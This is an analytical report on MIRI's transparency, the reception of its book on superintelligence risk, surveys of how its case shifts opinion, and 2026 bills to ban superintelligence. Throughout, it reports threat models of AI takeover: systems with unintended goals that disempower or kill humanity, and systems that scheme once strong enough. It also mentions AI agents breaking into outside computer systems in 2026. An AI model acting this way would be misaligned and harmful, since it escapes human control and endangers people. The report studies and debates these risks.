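The MIRI employee who replied argued mainly that having to justify every odd experiment in full would push MIRI towards whatever is easiest to explain. He quoted a colleague who joked that wages are for people who can prove the value of their work within an hour, which was why the colleague was on a salary. He wrote that donors who want to buy a specific, known product should give less to MIRI, and that he didn't think MIRI was entitled to anyone's money.

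Many charities change their projects often. The Clean Air Task Force, for example, has run political campaigns that differed greatly from one another. Such groups still have to tell funders what worked and what it cost, and a funder has to choose between them and MIRI.

When pressed, the employee counted both the book and agent foundations as successes, and said the failed research push had still been the right bet. He had learned that projects need an owner with a clear vision, and that small, well-defined ones succeed more often. He could not break the budget down by project. He said MIRI rarely divides a fixed sum. It has a core administration that always needs money, a pool it can spend freely, and allies who may pay for a particular project if the pool runs short. The only comparison he could offer to help an outsider judge future projects was the book, which had also been new to MIRI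 and had gone well.

His argument is good when applied to plans. In 2013 nobody could have predicted what research on logical uncertainty would find, and a funder who insisted on predictable results would never have paid for logical induction. But it is a poor reason for not reporting on the past, which is mostly what the user asked about. For example, MIRI has disclosed that the book cost far more than it earned, but not how much more, so a donor can't tell whether the same money would have done more good elsewhere, or even on other work at MIRI.

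The employee also wrote that when MIRI's staff give a project a certain chance of working out, they "seem to be actually pretty calibrated", meaning that about one in five of the projects they give a 20% chance succeeds. MIRI could let people check this by publishing its forecasts when projects start and the results when they end. Soares used to do something similar, when he rated each year's research and predicted the next year's ratings. With such a record, MIRI could go on backing long shots and donors could see whether it chooses them well. MIRI is under little financial pressure to keep one, because donors who give millions can ask its leaders questions in private.

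## Whether the campaign persuades experts and governments

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reached far more people than MIRI's mathematical research had. Readers who already followed the AI safety debate disagreed about the book, and some of its sharpest critics also fear superintelligence.

### An argument older than deep learning

Clara Collier called the book "a regression" in *More Was Possible*, her September 2025 review for the magazine *Asterisk*. By her account, Yudkowsky worked out the core story between about 2005 and 2008. In that story, an AI system rapidly improves itself until it surpasses all humans combined, ends up with goals nobody intended, and kills everyone because keeping people alive doesn't serve those goals. He then expected programmers to write such a system by hand and thought little of neural networks. Developers now train neural networks on enormous amounts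 of human writing, yet in Collier's view "nothing about the core MIRI story has changed".

Collier's best example is the phrase "grown, not crafted", which Yudkowsky and Soares use to argue that a model will have strange values. But Yudkowsky had already reached that conclusion by 2006, when he assumed that people would craft AI. He argued then that a system's values would shift abruptly as it made itself more intelligent. Collier thinks the two men use facts about current models when the facts help them and otherwise rely on pure reasoning. For instance, they describe how an early Microsoft chatbot sent jealous, angry messages to a journalist, but don't mention that developers have since made such outbursts very rare.

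Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee speaking for himself, answered this charge in the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*. He wrote that the type of AI "was never a crux". As he understands Yudkowsky, the claim covers any system powerful enough to do what people want from superintelligence, such as ending all wars. On this view, it is far easier to build such a system that doesn't care about people than one that does, whatever the method. Deep learning makes matters worse because developers understand the result less well. Sabien compared predicting the type of AI to predicting the moves of Stockfish, a chess program that people can easily tell will win even though they can't tell which moves it will make.

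This answer is consistent, and it explains how the conclusion could still hold after such a large change in technology. The chess comparison is weaker, because people know that Stockfish wins from having seen it win, but nobody has seen a superintelligence act. Sabien also counted deception and hacking by current models as predictions that came true. If bad behaviour in current models supports MIRI's case, developers' success in reducing it should count against that case, at least a little. Another commenter pointed out that "hard to make safe" is a much weaker claim than "everyone dies". An AI system might win and then strike a deal with people, or care about nothing and end up as a tool.

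### One attempt or many

Collier also objected that Yudkowsky and Soares barely defend fast takeoff, the idea that AI will leap from below human ability to far above it. She counted two sentences on it in the introduction. She thinks their claim that humanity will get only one real attempt at aligning a superintelligence depends on such a leap. If AI improves gradually, developers can learn from their mistakes on weaker systems.

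*Contra Collier on IABIED*, a rebuttal that appears to come from a MIRI researcher, disputes both points. In the story at the centre of the book, the AI system can't improve itself much until it has disempowered humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote it that way to show that their argument didn't need a fast takeoff. A commenter on *More Was Possible* had also noticed that the fictional system considers making itself smarter but decides against it because it hasn't solved its own alignment problem. As for having one attempt, the rebuttal compares superintelligence to an asteroid on course for Earth. People have learned a lot from launching spacecraft, but they would still get only one chance to deflect the asteroid.

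Someone who appears to be Collier replied in the comments on *Contra Collier on IABIED* that MIRI's argument still needs "some kind of radical discontinuity", even if it isn't the classic one. The commenter argued that AI will keep improving until somebody builds a superintelligence, so the people who have to align it will live in a rather different world from today's, which affects their chances of success.

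The asteroid comparison supports Collier's argument more than MIRI's. Engineers who had practised on a hundred smaller asteroids would still get only one attempt at the big one, but they would be much more likely to succeed. So MIRI can argue that superintelligence is dangerous without assuming a fast takeoff. To argue that it would almost certainly kill everyone, MIRI has to explain why practice on weaker systems won't be enough. It has offered some reasons, such as the possibility that a system will start scheming only once it is strong enough to succeed. Fast takeoff has also become easier to defend since Collier wrote, now that METR has found AI research accelerating at Anthropic, probably because AI does so much of it.

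### Other assessments

Several other critics focused on MIRI's evidence and its certainty. Kraus (2025) reviewed the book for the legal publication *Lawfare* and made the argument stated in the review's title, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, called the book the closest thing to a canonical case for AI doom and faulted its lack of evidence. They have a stake in the debate because their critics tell them their own work will destroy the world.

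The philosopher Will MacAskill also criticised the book, and *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* disagreed with him. Apparently in response, MacAskill wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares are not arguing for a 10% chance of ruin. He added that someone could believe in such a chance and think that only a global moratorium would reduce it, but he didn't know anybody who did. MIRI's governance team comes fairly close to that view when it argues that a 10% risk of extinction would justify a halt. That argument would probably persuade more experts than the claim in the book's title.

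The book's most valuable endorsement came from Yoshua Bengio, who won a Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on neural networks. His support is evidence against the idea that nobody who understands deep learning takes MIRI seriously, though it doesn't mean he accepts every step of the argument. Mowshowitz, in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, described his review as "highly positive". Collier notes that Mowshowitz and Scott Alexander both recommended the book to general readers, though they were much less certain of its main premise. The reviewer in Transformer's *Book Review* thought it should be a wake-up call but found it a chore to read.

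So MIRI is credible to many informed readers as a source of warnings, and to far fewer as a source of probabilities.

### How MIRI handles disagreement

Collier complained that Yudkowsky and Soares spend the book "shadowboxing" with opponents who have bored them for decades. Most people who work on AI safety now expect future systems to resemble current ones closely enough for today's experiments to be useful. She thinks Yudkowsky and Soares compare these people to alchemists without properly addressing their reasons.

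A commenter on the fundraiser wrote that people at MIRI respond to criticism with rage and try to humiliate the critic, and he asked how such an organisation could be any good at advocacy. He also doubted that Yudkowsky understands deep learning, and said some experts in the field did too. Sabien replied that experts are split, and cited Geoffrey Hinton as someone who has reservations but doesn't dismiss Yudkowsky for lacking technical expertise. The commenter answered that Hinton shares the fear of extinction but, as far as he knew, had never spoken about Yudkowsky's technical competence, and he asked for a prominent expert who would vouch for it. Bengio's endorsement doesn't address Yudkowsky's technical competence either.

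The critic had said that around 2015 or 2016 Yudkowsky still expected symbolic AI, the older approach based on hand-written rules, to reach AGI before deep learning did. Another commenter cited a 2008 post in which Yudkowsky wrote that the usual sort of symbolic AI would never produce general intelligence. The critic later found the old exchanges and added a note saying he had misremembered important details.

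MIRI's staff answer critics, sometimes at great length. Besides Sabien's long comments and the rebuttal to Collier, a MIRI alignment researcher wrote a detailed and friendly reply to a critical review by the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog. The tone varies a good deal. In the rebuttal to Collier, the writer asked readers to point out any oversights and admitted that MIRI can be abrasive about other people's hopes. Sabien, however, wrote that Collier hadn't convincingly shown that she had read the book.

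MIRI has a strategic reason not to prioritize these arguments. Duleba's 2024 plan put policymakers ahead of AI experts, which implies that a question from a senator's adviser deserves more time than one from a machine learning researcher.

Sabien argued that people who can't judge the technical dispute can still learn from how widely the experts disagree. Physicists don't disagree wildly about what will happen inside a reactor, because they understand reactors. If AI experts disagree wildly about whether an invention will kill everyone, he argued, they don't understand it, and ordinary people are right to be alarmed. He also thought it strange that critics have to prove the danger when developers don't have to prove that the technology is a good idea. This is a strong argument for caution, but it doesn't show that everyone will die, because the same disagreement is a reason to doubt MIRI's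 estimate too.

### What MIRI's case does to people's opinions

The closest thing to a test of the book is a survey of the audience at an event at Harvard where Soares spoke on 11 March, reported in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026). Soares talked for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then interviewed him for 35 minutes, raising objections, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

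About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered the same anonymous questions before and after. The main question was how likely future AI is to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, if companies carry on largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares used the middle of each range to calculate averages. The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose by one range, from 50% to 70%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 kept them the same.

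Newcomers moved most. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the subject before.

| Earlier familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

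The last row represents two people who changed their minds, so it can't support a claim that experts find MIRI unconvincing. Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. Someone who had just changed their mind may have decided in hindsight that they hadn't known much, which would exaggerate the difference between the rows.

The survey had no control group and no follow-up weeks later, and one of its two authors was the speaker. The audience was also atypical. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. AI researchers who answered a similar question about the risk that year gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The survey is decent evidence that hearing MIRI's case for an hour moves interested newcomers by about ten points immediately afterward.

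*AI X-risk in the News* provides similar evidence about Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *TIME*. For this study, the Existential Risk Observatory, which tracks public awareness of the danger, asked people to estimate the probability of human extinction before and after seeing one news item. Yudkowsky's article raised the mean estimate by 11 points, the most of any item. Items from CNN and CNBC raised it by 9, and another *TIME* article, by Barten and Yampolskiy, raised it by only about 4. The researchers thought people responded more to reputable outlets, but that can't explain the gap between two articles in the same magazine. Yudkowsky's bluntness might explain it, which would support Duleba's approach, but the articles also differed in other ways.

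Experts may be harder to move. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or work experience in machine learning. He gave each of them, at random, a warning by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy or Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a news article that didn't mention extinction. The experts rated nine statements before and after reading, and their opinions didn't clearly change. None of the texts came from MIRI, so this is only an indirect sign of how experts would respond to the book. Field also found that 63% of the group knew at most the name of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals will seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. The least concerned experts knew least about AI safety. MIRI could take this as a sign that experts need to hear the argument, but people who find a danger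 implausible also have little reason to read about it.

Raising someone's estimate doesn't necessarily make them do anything about it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports little strong evidence that prominent warnings about extinction had made the public more interested in regulating AI, and argues that campaigners may do better to talk about nearer harms. Awareness has grown since then. The Existential Risk Observatory regularly asks Americans to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century, and counts how many include AI without any prompting. In Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, the figure came from about 300 people on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. By the time of Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, it had risen by ten points.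 If the second sample was as large as the first, the standard error of the difference is

> √(0.24 × 0.76/300 + 0.34 × 0.66/300) ≈ 0.037,

or 3.7 points, so the rise is unlikely to be chance. The Observatory's writer guessed that faster progress in AI and the "rogue AI summer" of 2026 had caused it. That was the summer when AI agents from OpenAI and other companies broke into outside computer systems.

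### Two bills to ban superintelligence

Lawmakers in the United States and Britain introduced bills to ban superintelligence in September 2026. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Bernie Sanders, an independent senator, and Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, summarises the American bill. The bill would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence, and would pause work on other advanced AI until a new federal department had set rules for it. An individual who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face the "corporate death penalty".

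Sanders and Casar define superintelligence broadly enough to make their bill stricter than its title suggests. The definition includes systems that merely match human abilities across many kinds of task, or that someone could easily modify to do so, which is nearer to what most people call AGI. It also includes any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. But the bill is weaker than the halt MIRI wants, because the wider pause would end once the department had its rules in place, whether or not anyone had solved alignment. The bill would also bind only the United States, although American policy would be to seek agreements that prevent superintelligence everywhere. Sanders told the Associated Press that Reagan had negotiated with Gorbachev over nuclear weapons and that "we can do that again now".

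Some people inside the industry supported the bill. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes an OpenAI safety researcher who said "we shouldn't be playing such games" and a Google DeepMind engineer who considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. Cappelletti gave the bill "long odds" in a Republican Congress. The Democrats have since won both houses, as the law firm WilmerHale notes in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), and will take control in January. Unfinished bills lapse when a new Congress begins, so Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce theirs. President Trump could veto it if Congress passed it.

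In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced his Artificial Superintelligence Bill on 8 September to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of such systems. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech proposing a new law, but such bills seldom pass without the government's help. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and ask him to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international agreement. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that they came from all the main parties and included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. The bill's next debate was due on 13 November, and at the end of that month Burnham still wasn't proposing a ban.

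In late 2025, Bourgon put MIRI's case to a committee of Canada's House of Commons. The Canadian government has since signed the Paris Call, an international statement on AI safety, but the statement doesn't involve halting any AI development.

### What governments have accepted so far

Burnham now describes the danger in terms close to MIRI's. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and that the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point". *Burnham* (Self, 2026) quotes a letter that the AI Security Institute had sent him. The institute's directors believed, with much uncertainty, that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's capacity to control them. They also wrote that "there is no reliable evidence" that present safety techniques will be good enough for much more capable systems.

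Burnham's proposals are far milder than his diagnosis. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) proposes that people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check their work, and bad actors should not get hold of the technology. Burnham hopes the G20 will adopt these proposals as a "Manchester Compact". A government could argue that the compact rules out superintelligence because nobody can meet the first condition for it, though Burnham has not argued this.

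During the opening week of the UN General Assembly in September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for "responsible pacing", while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI (Aguirre 2026, *Statement*). A week later, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments. Six companies have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year (Reuters 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

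Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call on 9 November, but the United States and China did not. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk (The Next Web, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*). Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global AI framework within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*).

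None of these measures would stop a company from training a larger model, but they might help to build MIRI's off switch. Governments would learn more about what companies are doing from auditors and incident reports, and a framework with independent oversight could one day be used to verify a halt. The off switch, though, depends mainly on knowing where the chips are and being able to shut them down, and neither the Accord's auditors nor the Paris Call's warnings would provide that. Governments have become far more willing since 2023 to talk about losing control of AI, but their willingness to ban anything has grown much less.

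### How much of this is MIRI's doing

MIRI's own evidence is modest. In December 2025, while asking for money, it said that its conversations with policymakers had become more productive over the past year and that several members of Congress had told it the book had "a valuable impact on their thinking". MIRI did not name them or say what they now thought, and it added that it remained to be seen how much of this would turn into action.

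The campaign's clearest link to a particular proposal is through Sanders, whom Yudkowsky and Soares briefed in early 2026, some months before he introduced his bill. He had other sources, though. Eight days before introducing it, he spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly, a Washington conference on AI legislation pictured in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The Assembly is a project of the Future of Life Institute, which is much larger than MIRI and campaigns for licensing AI companies and halting the most dangerous capabilities, especially self-improvement. Sanders also held a briefing with experts for his colleagues that month. Nobody has published an account of who persuaded him or who helped draft the bill.

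ControlAI, which published the lawmakers' letter, is the most visible campaigner in Britain. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, also made the case for a ban to a wider public in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), urging governments not to wait for "another warning shot". Burnham's change of tone followed events in which MIRI had no visible part: the AI Security Institute's letter, conversations with the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and a cyberattack on the department that pays benefits, which he said AI tools had made possible.

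Journalists mostly connected the bills with the summer's incidents. Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026) makes the link in its headline, and *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) attributes both countries' bills to growing fears of systems escaping human control. The timing fits this explanation, since the book had been out for almost a year when the bills appeared, while the worst incidents were only weeks or months old.

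But frightening incidents don't explain why anyone would choose a ban. Most governments saw the same events and settled on audits, testing and promises to share information. The lawmakers who went further had campaigners nearby who were proposing a more drastic remedy. MIRI roughly predicted this in January 2024, when it argued that officials would respond to a disaster by building on whatever preparations they found. Most likely, the incidents determined when politicians acted and the campaigners influenced what some of them asked for. It is much less clear how much credit each campaign group deserves, though on the public evidence ControlAI has a better claim than MIRI in Britain.

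Better evidence would have to come from lawmakers and their staff, who could say what they read and whose advice they took. It would also help to compare offices that MIRI had briefed with similar offices that it hadn't. MIRI could do this by randomly choosing which of two similar offices to visit first, then checking whether the offices it visited first were quicker to support a bill.

Even that would miss MIRI's indirect influence, which may be larger. Collier, despite her criticism, thinks most people in AI safety probably chose the field because of Yudkowsky in one way or another. If so, some of the people who now lobby for other organisations or write warnings inside government do so partly because of him. But that influence comes mostly from his writing before 2023, so it is weak evidence of whether MIRI was right to give up research for a campaign.
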